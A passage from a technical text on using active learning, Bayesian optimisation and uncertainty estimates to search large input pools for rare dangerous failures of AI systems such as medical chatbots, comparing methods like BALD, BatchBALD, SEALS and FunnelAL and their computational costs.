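Many researchers long believed that Gaussian processes were of little use beyond about 20 dimensions. The belief came from Bayesian optimisation, which uses the same loop as active learning to find the input where a function is highest. Hvarfner and colleagues argue that the trouble comes from keeping the length scale fixed, which amounts to assuming that the function gets much more complicated with every dimension added. If the length scale grows in proportion to √D, as distances do, the correlation stays the same, as in the last column of the table.

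The method gives each dimension its own length scale, with a prior whose centre grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. Fitting the model to the labels can then shorten the length scales of the dimensions that matter most. With this one change, ordinary Bayesian optimisation came first or second on all five large tasks tested, which had between 124 and 6,392 dimensions and included reducing the mass of a car and controlling a simulated humanoid robot.

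Later papers confirm the result but disagree about the reason. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) traces many earlier failures to a numerical fault. Software usually fits the length scale by starting from a default value and following the slope of the likelihood. In high dimensions, the slope at a short default can be too small for the computer to register, so the length scale stays at the default. Starting from √D/10 avoided this and gave results as good as those of the best existing methods, without a special prior. The paper also found that success at around 1,000 dimensions came from searching close to the best point so far, rather than from a surrogate that fitted the function well.

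Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, replaced the usual Gaussian process with linear regression. After they mapped the inputs onto a sphere to keep the search away from the corners of the space, the linear model matched the best methods on tasks with 60 to 6,392 dimensions. Yet it was often a poor model of the whole function, and when they trained on 400 evenly spread points and predicted 100 others, the usual Gaussian process generally made smaller errors. On points that an optimiser had chosen, the models were about equally accurate, perhaps because those points lay close together and almost any smooth function is approximately linear over a small region.

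The most recent comparison, *BO-Arena* by Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026), reimplements the leading methods and runs each one 20 times on six tasks. It finds no compelling evidence that neural networks or other complex surrogates beat a well-implemented Gaussian process with the scaled length scale. Extra rules to keep the search local also make no difference to the Gaussian process method on these tasks. This weakens the case for adding them but leaves open whether the method searches locally without them.

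These results refute the old limit of 20 dimensions for optimisation, but they provide much less evidence about whether a surrogate's uncertainty is right across the whole input space. An optimiser needs one very good point, which it can reach through a series of small improvements. A tester who wants a list of different failures has to know which distant regions are still uncertain, and a model that is accurate only near its recent tests can't identify them.

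Using the scaled length scale also means assuming that severity changes slowly. Where a small pocket of dangerous answers is surrounded by safe ones, severity changes quickly, and a surrogate with a long length scale will smooth the pocket away. Papenmeier and colleagues note that modelling such a function requires a short length scale, which brings back the original problem. They also note that two popular benchmarks have a simple structure that favours long length scales, so good scores on them may not carry over to other tasks.

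### What a Gaussian process costs

Fitting an exact Gaussian process to N labels requires a matrix of the correlations between every pair of labelled inputs. The matrix has N² entries, and solving equations with it takes about N³ steps. That is a billion steps for 1,000 labels and 8 trillion for 20,000. A million labels would take 10¹⁸ steps, and the matrix alone would fill 8 terabytes.

N is the number of labels, not candidates, so a tester who pays doctors to judge 500 answers will never notice the computing time an exact Gaussian process needs. That time matters when a program does the judging and labels are plentiful. One alternative is a linear model, whose computation grows only in proportion to N, as N × D². Doumont and colleagues used one to search for molecules in a 256-dimensional space with a budget of 20,000 evaluations. At that size, a linear model needs about 6,000 times fewer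 steps than an exact Gaussian process. Their model also did better than a leading method that approximates the Gaussian process.

*BO-Arena* tests an even simpler approach, fitting the model to only the last 100 observations. On problems with about 20,000 evaluations, Doumont and colleagues found this competitive with the same approximate method. But a tester mapping failures would lose a lot of information, because the surrogate would retain nothing about regions settled earlier.

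### Substitutes for a network's posterior

A neural network's posterior is a distribution over all its parameters at once. For a model with a billion parameters, just recording how each pair varies together would take about 10¹⁸ numbers. Three substitutes for the full posterior are common.

Dropout sampling uses a network trained with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at every training step. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that this training can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. The tester leaves dropout on after training and runs the same candidate many times, with different units off each time. The predictions serve as draws from the posterior, and BALD can be computed from these draws alone.

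An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, each from a different random starting point. The networks should agree on inputs where the training labels determine the answer, but may disagree on others because they can fit the labels in different ways. Their disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty.

The Laplace approximation takes one trained network and puts a normal distribution around its parameters, with a width set by the curvature of the training loss. If the loss rises steeply when a parameter changes, the data constrain that parameter tightly, and the distribution is narrow in that direction. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) notes that the method needs no retraining, but that the matrix of curvatures is hard to compute. Most practical versions therefore treat only the network's last layer as uncertain.

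| Substitute | Extra training | Cost of scoring one candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 20 samples | None, if the network already uses dropout | 20 runs |
| Ensemble of 5 | 4 more full trainings | 5 runs, one per network |
| Laplace, last layer only | None, apart from a short calculation | About 1 run |

Ensembles have the best record. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call them the gold standard because separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions, whereas a Laplace approximation covers only the neighbourhood of one. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that ensembles consistently did best when the data changed after training, that dropout tends to understate uncertainty, and that last-layer Laplace gave probabilities about as reliable as an ensemble's with almost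 no extra computation.

A substitute can have a better record than the alternatives and still be inaccurate. For some networks, researchers have run very long simulations that come close to the true posterior, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that approximations that take less computation often differ from it substantially. Small ensembles can also miss dangerous failures however well they are trained. Suppose that five networks were perfect draws from the posterior, and that a tenth of the posterior's weight was on explanations under which a certain question leads to an overdose. The chance that none of the five would predict the overdose is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. In that case, all five would predict that the question was safe, and the question's BALD score would be close to zero.

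### Uncertainty that more labels would remove

Even an accurate estimate of total uncertainty can mislead, because it combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. More labels would remove epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a shortage of data, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the outcome itself. BALD subtracts the noise, as the earlier example of two hypotheses showed, but this works only if the model can separate the two.

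Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, define the removable part of uncertainty as regret, the model's expected loss on an input minus that of the best possible predictor, which knows the true probabilities. Suppose a surrogate predicts that a chatbot will fail on a question with probability 0.5, and the loss is measured in bits. The surrogate's expected loss is 1 bit whatever the true probability is. If the chatbot fails half the time on that question, the best predictor also loses 1 bit and the regret is zero. If the true probability is 0.02, the best predictor loses only 0.14 bits and the regret is 0.86 bits. When the posterior is exact, a candidate's BALD score equals its expected regret.

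Researchers usually cannot check this, because a dataset with one label per input does not reveal the true probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues used datasets in which many people had labelled every item, and treated the distribution of their answers as the true probabilities. They compared 14 methods on how well each identified the inputs with high regret, and on three more widely used tests: detecting unfamiliar inputs, choosing data for active learning, and deciding when a model should decline to answer. The rankings differed across tests, and some methods near the top on one were near the bottom on another.

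The ideal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends only on how common an input is in the familiar and unfamiliar collections, so it is the same for any model, good or bad. Showing that an uncertainty measure can detect unfamiliar inputs therefore doesn't show that it flags the inputs the model gets wrong.

A tester looking for dangerous answers may not want to rely on regret alone either. Finding a question that makes a chatbot recommend an overdose half the time is important, even if the surrogate already estimates that probability exactly and more labels would not improve the estimate.

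The division also depends on the model's inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as noise under one set of features and as missing knowledge under another. For example, the errors in a chatbot's dosage advice may look random if a surrogate's inputs leave out the child's weight, but may become predictable once the weight is included.

### Success without an accurate posterior

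Active learning often works with large networks in practice, although the discussion so far suggests it should fail. The best evidence comes from pretrained models, which have already learned from a large, general dataset before training on the tester's labels.

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested active learning on Waterbirds, a dataset that poses the same problem as the tank parable. Other researchers had made it by editing photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. In the training pictures, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appear over water and 95 per cent of the landbirds over land, so a model can score well by looking at the background. In the test pictures, the backgrounds are evenly mixed. The acquisition function was simple and used no posterior. It chose for labelling the pictures for which the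 model's most probable answer had the lowest probability.

| Dataset and task | Saving in labels compared with random choice | Gain in accuracy for the same labels |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbird or waterbird | 5 times fewer | 11 points |
| iWildCam: animals in photographs from new camera sites | 1.8 times fewer | 9 points |
| Treeperson: is there a person in the picture? | 1.6 times fewer | 2 points |
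| Amazon: star ratings given by new reviewers | 1.3 times fewer | 1 point |

On Waterbirds, the pretrained model picked pictures with mismatched birds and backgrounds far more often than random selection would, even though it wasn't told that backgrounds mattered. Accuracy on those pictures rose by 25 points. Networks of the same design without pretraining gained nothing from active learning or did worse than with random selection. A deeper pretrained network did no better than a shallower one, but a network pretrained on a smaller collection of pictures lost its advantage on iWildCam. Pretraining therefore mattered more than the number of parameters.

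Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the features that matter linearly separable, the setting where the theory of active learning is strongest. To test this, they trained a linear classifier on the networks' internal features to identify the four combinations of bird and background. It was right 40 per cent of the time with pretraining and 31 per cent without, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The difference fits their explanation but seems small for a fivefold reduction in the labels needed.

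Other experiments found smaller savings. *Plex* (2022), a study of large pretrained models, found that a similar rule needed roughly 20 to 30 per cent fewer labels than random choice. Pretraining made the results worse at most of the labelling budgets tested in *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021), where a pretrained network chose the pictures used to train a second network from scratch. The choices may have suited the second network badly because it did not share the first one's features. A surrogate in a failure search chooses inputs for itself, so the results of Tamkin and colleagues are more relevant to it.

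Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) worked with a much larger system in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. Developers of language models often show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a model to predict the choice. The labels are noisy, since two people typically agree only 60 to 75 per cent of the time. Training several copies of a 7-billion-parameter model would cost too much, so the researchers froze one copy, used it to turn every text into an embedding, and trained an ensemble of small networks on the embeddings.

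Plain BALD did no better than random choice on the main dataset, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts. It chose each large batch of labels without updating partway through, and only about 70 per cent of the prompts in a batch were distinct. The proposed method adds a second term to the BALD score, which ignores the preference labels and rewards prompts from thinly covered parts of the embedding space. This method needed 33 per cent fewer labels than random choice on the Reddit data and 68 per cent fewer on news summaries, which were absent from training. The reduction on Reddit was about the same with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, and BALD alone still gave no benefit. A larger model therefore did not fix the uncertainty estimate, but the added term made up for much of its weakness.

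Both experiments worked because choosing the next label requires only a good ranking. If the surrogate's standard deviations for the four medical chatbot questions were all half what they should be, BALD would still rank the questions in the same order, and the straddle rule would still pick the child's dose first. But the estimated probability that the random symbols produce a dangerous answer would fall from 6 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and a tester who keeps every input with a probability above 5 per cent on the danger list would remove them. Poor uncertainty estimates may therefore be good enough for deciding what to test next but far too poor for declaring a region safe.

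### When an embedding is enough

In the successful cases, the model choosing the labels used features from a network that had already learned which differences between inputs tend to matter, rather than raw pixels or words. This can make the problem effectively low-dimensional even if the embedding has several hundred dimensions, because the difficulty depends on how many directions in the embedding space affect severity and how quickly severity changes along them. If only three directions matter, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has 1,000 points, regardless of the embedding's length. The surrogate still has to learn from its labels which three directions matter, but that is far easier than covering the whole space.

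All of this depends on inputs with similar embeddings being similarly dangerous, which general pretraining doesn't guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues found that active learning did no better than random selection, and sometimes worse, on images of tumour tissue and satellite photographs, which look very different from the images their networks were pretrained on. Methods that measure uncertainty as distance from the labelled data have the same weakness because they depend on the geometry of the learned features (*Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, 2026). Melo and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which an embedding scatters nonsensical prompts widely and their method keeps selecting them for variety.

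The greatest loss comes when an embedding puts a failure in the same place as harmless inputs. Suppose 1,000 questions about children's doses have almost identical embeddings, and the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to just one, in which the child weighs 1.2 kg instead of 12. A surrogate that uses only the embeddings has to make the same prediction for all 1,000. If the tester labels 300 of them at random, there is a 70 per cent chance that all 300 verdicts are "safe". If they are, and the surrogate started with every failure rate equally probable, the BALD score of another question from the group would fall from 0.28 bits before the first label to 0.002 bits after the last, so the search would move elsewhere and leave the dangerous question untested.

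More labels would not correct the surrogate. With enough of them, it would correctly learn that one question in 1,000 in this group is dangerous, but it would treat the rest of the variation as noise. The tester would then have to choose questions within the group at random and would need about 500 tests on average to find the failure. An embedding that recorded the child's weight could let the surrogate learn that variation.

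Taking the embedding from the target system can make this worse. If the chatbot gives the wrong dose because its internal features barely distinguish 1.2 kg from 12 kg, a surrogate that uses those features cannot distinguish them either. A second embedding from an unrelated model or simple features such as the numbers in the question may help. The clearest sign that an embedding is too coarse is that it places inputs judged "safe" close to inputs judged "dangerous", but the tester can see this only after finding at least one of the failures.

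## The cost of scoring every candidate

The third condition is that scoring a candidate costs so little, compared with buying a label, that the tester can score every candidate before each choice. In the darkness example there was nothing to score, because the best picture was always the one in the middle of the remaining interval. When the surrogate is a neural network, each score takes at least one forward pass, meaning one run of the network on the candidate. Over a whole search, the cost comes to

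selection cost = N × K × R × c

where N is the number of candidates in the pool, K is the number of posterior samples (20 for dropout sampling, say, or 5 for an ensemble of five networks), R is the number of rounds and c is the cost of one forward pass.

### What one pass over a large pool costs

Suppose the pool holds 10 billion texts of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) and the surrogate is a language model with 70 billion parameters. A network performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so one text takes 2 × 70 billion × 500, or 7 × 10¹³ operations, and the whole pool takes 7 × 10²³ operations. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most neural networks, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so one GPU would need nearly 500,000 hours to score every text once. At 2 dollars an hour, that costs about a million dollars. If the tester then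 buys 10,000 labels at a dollar each, choosing which texts to label has cost about 100 times as much as the labels.

Scoring one candidate costs about a hundredth of a cent, but the total cost is large because the pool holds a million candidates for every label the tester can afford. That total covers only one pass with one set of parameters, and a full search needs many more passes.

| Plan for buying 10,000 labels | Forward passes | Approximate price |
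|---|---|---|
| One pass over the pool | 10¹⁰ | 1 million dollars |
| One pass with 20 posterior samples | 2 × 10¹¹ | 20 million dollars |
| 20 samples, 100 rounds of 100 labels | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 billion dollars |
| 20 samples, 10,000 rounds of one label | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 200 billion dollars |

The condition can also fail because labels are too cheap. Suppose the target system is a chatbot with 70 billion parameters and a second model of the same size judges its answers. Each label then takes two runs and costs about 0.02 cents. If one question in 10,000 causes a failure, random testing finds one for every $2 spent. Scoring those 10,000 questions with a 70-billion-parameter surrogate would cost $1, so even a perfect surrogate could at most halve the cost of finding a failure. If a program judges the answers instead, the surrogate has to be far smaller than the target system to be worth using.

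### Choosing labels in batches

The simplest factor to reduce is R, the number of rounds. A tester who requests 10,000 labels in batches of 100 needs 100 rounds instead of 10,000. Batches also interrupt the labellers less often. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) gives the example of a medical specialist who labels a single MRI scan and then has to wait for the model to retrain before seeing the next one.

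The value of a batch depends on how much its members overlap, but there are too many possible batches to compare them all. There are 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 candidates from a pool of 1,000, and about 10⁸⁴² ways to choose 100 from 10 billion. The usual shortcut is to take the candidates with the highest individual scores, but these are often near-duplicates, because rewordings of a high-scoring question score high for the same reasons.

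The earlier pair of hypotheses about a chatbot shows what goes wrong. They predict failure on a question with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives the question a BALD score of 0.531 bits. A reworded version has the same score, so the two together appear to be worth 1.06 bits. That is impossible, since only 1 bit is needed to determine which hypothesis is true. The correct figure comes from treating both labels as a single result:

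BatchBALD(x₁, x₂) = H(y₁, y₂) − average H(y₁) − average H(y₂)

The first term is the entropy of the pair of labels, and the averages are over the posterior, as in BALD. Here the result is 1.680 − 0.469 − 0.469 = 0.742 bits, so the second question adds only 0.211 bits. A question on an unrelated subject with a BALD score of 0.3 would be a better second choice, even though it ranks lower on its own.

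BatchBALD builds a batch one candidate at a time, always adding the one that raises the joint information most. Kirsch and colleagues prove that the batch's score is at least 63 per cent of the highest possible score. They tested the method on a version of the MNIST digits with three slightly different copies of every picture. With batches of 10, plain BALD did worse than random choice, while BatchBALD still did well. On the ordinary digits, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95 per cent accuracy and BALD needed 250.

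The method becomes hard to compute as the batch grows, because the entropy of a set of labels is a sum over every combination they could take. With ten possible classes, a batch of ten pictures has 10 billion combinations. Kirsch and colleagues therefore calculated the entropy exactly for about the first four pictures in a batch and estimated it from 10,000 sampled combinations after that. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) proposes a further approximation for large batches. According to *Minimum-Margin Active Learning* (2019), other ways of keeping a batch varied also require much more computation as the batch grows, increasing at least with the size of the pool times the square of the batch size.

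Cluster-Margin, described in *Batch Active Learning at Scale* (Rostamizadeh, Rajagopalan and colleagues, 2021), avoids most of this work by grouping the whole pool into clusters of similar candidates only once, before the first round. In each round, it finds the candidates with the smallest margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most probable classes. It then takes candidates from their clusters in turn, so that no single cluster fills the batch. It clearly beat earlier methods on a collection of almost 10 million images, with batches of 100,000 to a million labels. Batches that large suit a developer who is buying training data in bulk, but even the smallest is ten times the entire budget of a tester who can pay for 10,000 human verdicts.

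Margin also needs only one forward pass per candidate, so it reduces K to 1. *Is margin all you need?* (2022) compared margin with several newer methods on tabular data and recommends continuing to use it for such data.

Neither method reduces the number of candidates the tester has to score in each round. Larger batches also reduce the benefit of active learning, as in the darkness example when the tester chose all ten pictures in advance.

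### Scoring with a smaller model

The next factor is c, the compute needed for a forward pass. *Selection via Proxy* (2019) tested whether a small model could choose which examples to label for training a large one. Although the small models made more mistakes, their scores were useful for selection. Selection took about a tenth of the time, and the large model's final error was often within 0.1 percentage points of what it would have been without the small model.

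In the worked example, a tenfold saving would cut the cost of one pass to $100,000, still ten times the cost of the labels. A proxy with 70 million parameters would cut it to about $1,000. But the experiments used images and product reviews in which every class had hundreds or thousands of examples. They show that a small model can be used to select ordinary examples worth labelling, but not whether it can be used to find a kind of failure that occurs once in a million texts.

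The tester can save much more by storing embeddings. An encoder with 100 million parameters could embed all 10 billion texts for about 1,400 dollars, and would only have to do it once. If each embedding has 384 numbers and the surrogate is a linear model, a score then takes fewer than 1,000 operations instead of 7 × 10¹³. Extra rounds and posterior samples cost almost nothing, but the embeddings take up about 15 terabytes.

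*FunnelAL* (Rostami and Goodwin, 2026) stored embeddings for 2.15 million photographs of plants and animals and fitted a linear model after every 20 labels. Scoring the whole pool took about 5 seconds a round on one machine. If the time grows in proportion to the pool, scoring 10 billion candidates would take about six and a half hours a round. That is slow on one machine, but the work is easy to divide among many.

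Cohen-Addad, Kunapuli and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Low-Rank Structure for Data Selection*, combine the two kinds of score. They consider it impractical to run a large language model on every data point, so they run it on a small fraction and use embeddings to decide which other points matter. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the model's average loss on the selected points is close to that on the whole dataset. This guarantee is useful for choosing training data but offers little to a tester looking for dangerous failures, because a group of texts that makes up a millionth of the dataset has almost no effect on the average and could be missing from the selection.

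Embeddings therefore help greatly to restore the third condition, as long as the surrogate is a simple model on top of a fixed network. But such a surrogate can't distinguish a failure from harmless inputs that have the same embedding.

### Scoring a random part of the pool

A tester who wants a more powerful surrogate has to reduce N. The simplest way is to score a fresh random sample of the pool in each round and ignore the rest. If a share q of the pool is good enough to be worth labelling, the probability that n random candidates include at least one such candidate is

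1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

This probability does not depend on the size of the pool. A random sample of 300 candidates has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the top 1 per cent, whether the pool holds 100,000 texts or 10 billion.

| Candidates the tester would accept | Chance that 300 random candidates include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 95% | 300 |
| Top 0.1% | 26% | 3,000 |
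| Top 0.01% | 3% | 30,000 |
| Top millionth | 0.03% | 3 million |

Random sampling works well when good candidates are common. A developer choosing training data usually loses little by labelling an example from the top 1 per cent instead of the best one. But if only one question in a million leads to a dangerous answer, a sample of 300 will almost never contain one. Drawing a new sample in each of 100 rounds raises the chance of finding one to only about 3 per cent.

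*AnchorAL* (Lesci and Vlachos, 2024) reports an example of this limit in a pool of product descriptions. The model had to learn to recognise agricultural products, which made up 0.09 per cent of the pool. A random sample of 10,000 descriptions contains about nine of them, and a sample of 1,000 about one. With random samples of roughly 1,000, the model's score on agricultural products, added up over the whole run, was 33.6. It was 73.5 when the program chose a similar number of candidates for their resemblance to labelled examples.

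A newer method uses random samples to improve the pool rather than to save computation. In *Cleaning the Pool*, Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2025) apply several acquisition functions to random samples, each containing 40 per cent of the pool. Every function selects ten batches, each from a new sample. The program keeps every candidate that at least one function selected, discards the others and repeats the process five times. Final selections from the filtered pool were better than those of any single method across six image datasets and three pretrained networks. But ten samples of 40 per cent add up to four times the pool, so each acquisition function needs four times the computation of an ordinary pass in the first round alone.

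Filtering also tends to remove unexpected failures. Huseljic and colleagues show that a candidate's probability of surviving one round is at least 1 − (1 − 0.4p)¹⁰, where p is the chance that the function most favourable to it selects it from a sample that contains it. The chance of surviving all five rounds is at least 97 per cent if p is 1 in every round, but this lower bound falls to 0.4 per cent if p is 0.1 in every round. The method treats candidates that no function favours as uninformative, and it cannot distinguish them from a dangerous question that every surrogate confidently predicts to be safe.

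### Scoring only the neighbours of labelled items

Another way to reduce N is to look only near the examples that already have labels. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou and colleagues, 2020) describes a version called SEALS. It needs an index, a data structure that quickly finds the stored embeddings closest to a given one. At first, SEALS scores only the nearest neighbours of the seed set, typically 100 for each item. Whenever the tester labels a candidate, the program adds that candidate's neighbours to the candidates. The number of candidates therefore depends on how many examples the tester has labelled, and hardly at all on the size of the pool.

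Coleman and colleagues searched for 611 rare classes of image, starting each search with a seed set of 5 images of the class and 95 others. The table compares SEALS with scoring the whole pool. Both methods choose the images with the most uncertain predictions. Quality is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the model ranks images of the class above all others.

| Collection | Images in pool | Share scored by SEALS | Quality, whole pool | Quality, SEALS |
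|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 639,906 | 6.6% | 0.695 | 0.695 |
| OpenImages | 6.8 million | 0.8% | 0.399 | 0.386 |
| Images from an internet company | 10 billion | about 0.1% | 0.508 | 0.504 |

On the 10 billion images, SEALS completed a round in seconds on one 24-core machine, whereas scoring the whole pool took several minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of cores. SEALS saved even more time with an acquisition function that compares every candidate with every other. Choosing 200 ImageNet images to label took 4,589 seconds with the whole pool and 1.5 seconds with SEALS. Random samples did much worse than neighbours. On OpenImages, a random sample had to be at least five times as large as the SEALS set to train an equally good model, and even with a sample ten times as large, active learning found fewer images of the rare class.

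In SEALS, the set of candidates keeps growing and changes less each round. AnchorAL, proposed by Lesci and Vlachos, addresses this weakness. In each round, it picks ten varied labelled examples from each class, called anchors, finds the 50 nearest unlabelled neighbours of each, and scores at most about 1,000 candidates. On the agricultural products, choosing examples to label took 4.4 minutes in total, compared with 85 minutes for SEALS. Scoring the whole pool was so slow that the tester could get only 475 labels within a six-hour limit. For the same number of labels, AnchorAL's model was only slightly better than that of SEALS (64.9 against 63.7 on the summed score), so its main advantage was speed.

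FunnelAL looks for neighbours only around examples of the class it is trying to find. It starts with one such example and one other image, retrieves up to 5,000 candidates and ranks them with a small neural network. At first it selects for labelling the candidates most likely to belong to the class, and later it mixes in some uncertain ones. Rostami and Goodwin compared it with the other methods on the 2.15 million photographs, searching for 20 species that each made up about 0.01 per cent of the pool. Every method used stored embeddings and 600 labels. F1 measures the accuracy of a classifier trained on the labels, with 1 as a perfect score.

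| Method | Share of the species' photographs found | F1 | Selection time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunnelAL | 82% | 0.58 | 105 |
| SEALS, choosing the most probable | 81% | 0.59 | 876 |
| SEALS, choosing the most uncertain | 30% | 0.60 | 862 |
| AnchorAL, choosing the most uncertain | 36% | 0.45 | 837 |
| Whole pool, choosing the most uncertain | 51% | 0.73 | 151 |
| Whole pool, choosing the least certain of the predicted members | 84% | 0.72 | 68 |
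| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.20 | almost 0 |

At this size, restricting the pool brought little benefit. Scoring every photograph was faster than any method except random choice, and it found the most photographs of the species by the end, although FunnelAL found them earlier in the run. Part of the gap in time arose because Rostami and Goodwin's implementations of SEALS and AnchorAL looked up neighbours one item at a time. But the result also fits the cost formula, because with stored embeddings and a linear model, computing a score takes less computation than finding a neighbour. Lesci and Vlachos, by contrast, retrained a whole language model in every round, so each score needed a new forward pass. Neighbour search is therefore most useful when the surrogate is a large network that changes from round to round, or when the pool holds billions of candidates.

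The acquisition function mattered more than the pool. SEALS found 81 per cent of the photographs when it labelled the most probable ones and 30 per cent when it labelled the most uncertain. A tester who wants a list of failures therefore has a strong reason to look for probable failures once the search has found a few. Labelling uncertain photographs from the whole pool, however, produced the better classifier.

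### How neighbour search misses a group of failures

All the neighbour methods assume that undiscovered failures lie close to something with a label. Suppose a pool contains a million questions to a medical chatbot. To keep the geometry simple, suppose also that the embeddings lie along a line, with the questions numbered in order from 1 to 1,000,000. The 100 nearest neighbours of a question are then the 50 on either side of it. The chatbot gives dangerous answers to two groups of questions:

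- Group A, numbers 200,001 to 200,100, asks about children's doses of a certain drug.
- Group B, numbers 700,001 to 700,100, asks whether a herbal remedy is safe to take with a blood thinner.

The tester knows about the first problem but not the second. As in the SEALS experiments, the seed set contains 5 dangerous questions, all from group A, and 95 safe ones chosen at random. The program collects their neighbours, at most 10,000 questions, or 1 per cent of the pool. These include a question from group B only if a safe seed lies within 50 places of the group, which has a probability of about 1 per cent.

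The surrogate learns that questions resembling group A are dangerous. The tester labels the questions with the highest predicted risk and finds all 100 failures in the group within two or three batches of 100. The highest scores then belong to safe questions just outside group A, and each label there extends the search by at most 50 places. Group B is about 500,000 places away, so the search would need about 10,000 labels to reach it, even if every label extended it in the right direction.

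One of the safe seeds is probably much closer to group B, typically about 5,000 places, or 100 labels, away. But the surrogate predicts that the questions around a safe seed are safe too, so the program does not label them. With a budget of 2,000 labels, the search ends with half of the dangerous questions undiscovered.

The tester could not tell from these results that failures remain. The search found many failures at first and then none for more than a thousand labels, as it would if there were none left to find. Rostami and Goodwin suggest that testers could treat a sustained fall in the rate of new discoveries as a sign that a search is nearly complete. In this example, a tester following that rule would stop before the search reached group B.

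The theory behind SEALS doesn't cover this case. Coleman and colleagues prove that the number of labels it needs is roughly proportional to

d × (γ/δ + log(dδ/ε))

where d is the number of dimensions in the embedding, γ is the distance from a seed to the examples of the opposite class, δ is the distance the search can cover in one step and ε is the error allowed. The first term describes a slow walk towards the boundary between the classes, and the second a fast search, much like the binary search in the darkness example, once the boundary is near. But the proof assumes that a flat boundary separates the two classes. All the dangerous inputs then lie on one side of it in a single region, which rules out a second group like B.

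The examples in a real class are often scattered. Coleman and colleagues linked each image in a class to its nearest neighbours and measured the largest connected group. In OpenImages, this group contained 94 per cent of the pictures of rats but only 26 per cent of the pictures of thumbs. For rats, SEALS and scoring the whole pool both reached an average precision of 0.60. For thumbs, SEALS reached 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the whole pool. In the photographs of plants and animals, 3 of FunnelAL's 100 runs never found a second picture of the species. The program labelled all 511 neighbours of its one example and then had to choose at random.

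Scoring the whole pool might not find group B either. A surrogate trained on dangerous answers only about children's doses may give questions about herbal remedies a low score. Lesci and Vlachos call this path dependence, because the first labels determine which candidates get all the later ones, and they cite earlier research in which a search used up its budget before it reached a new group. On OpenImages, SEALS and the whole-pool search found the same share of the rare images, about 35 per cent, which suggests that the whole-pool search rarely found groups that SEALS missed.

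Neighbour search does the most harm when the surrogate has useful information that did not come from the labels. A large language model's training data may have included the fact that the herbal remedy is dangerous with a blood thinner, so the model could give group B a high score in the first round. Under SEALS, it never scores those questions because they are not close to any labelled item. Restricting the pool therefore saves the most money on the same surrogates that might have found the missing group.

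Looking at more neighbours has limited benefit. On OpenImages, raising the number from 100 to 1,000 increased the quality of SEALS from 0.386 to 0.395, close to the 0.399 for the whole pool. In the example, it would reduce the distance to group B from 10,000 labels to 1,000, but the surrogate's scores would still not direct the search towards that group. With AnchorAL, more neighbours made the results worse because common examples crowded out the rare ones.

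A single labelled failure from group B would solve the problem, since its neighbours would include at least half of the group and the next few labels would bring in the rest. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people could add such examples by hand when they notice that a search has missed part of a class. To do so, the tester needs another way to find the first failure of each kind.

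## Finding the first example of a rare failure

The fourth condition is that early labels show where to look next. In the darkness example, the first label ruled out half the line, whatever the result. When failures are rare, the first label is almost always "safe", which rules out one candidate and perhaps a few others like it. Neighbour search, like any method that works outwards from known failures, cannot start until someone finds the first one.

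### What random search costs

Suppose a tester labels n candidates at random from a pool in which the prevalence of failures is p. The chance that all of them are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, this has to fall to 0.05, which happens when pn reaches ln 20, or about 3. So the tester needs

n ≈ 3/p

| Prevalence | Labels for a 95% chance of one failure | Average labels to collect 50 failures |
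|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 500,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 50 million |

The arithmetic is the same as for scoring a random part of the pool, except that every candidate needs a label. If people judge the answers at a dollar each, finding a failure that occurs once in a million candidates costs about $3 million. A program that runs and judges each test for 0.02 cents could do the same search for $600, so random search is a serious option when a program can judge the answers. But if the program wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, people would have to check about 3,000 false alarms to find the three or so real failures.

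### Why no selection rule does much better

Dasgupta proved that the difficulty does not come from choosing at random. The candidates in the proof lie on a circle. The target system either never fails or fails only on one small slice, which holds a share ε of the candidates. Take ε to be one in a million:

1. Cut the circle into a million slices that do not overlap. The failures may fill any one of them.
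2. Test a candidate. If it is safe, the tester can cross off the slice it came from, but learns nothing about which of the other 999,999 is dangerous.
3. Until a test fails, every verdict is "safe". A selection rule has no varied results to respond to, so its choices up to that point might as well be a list written in advance.
4. If every slice is equally likely to be the dangerous one, a list of n tests includes it with a probability of at most n in a million. A 50 per cent chance of finding a failure therefore takes 500,000 tests, and a 95 per cent chance takes 950,000.

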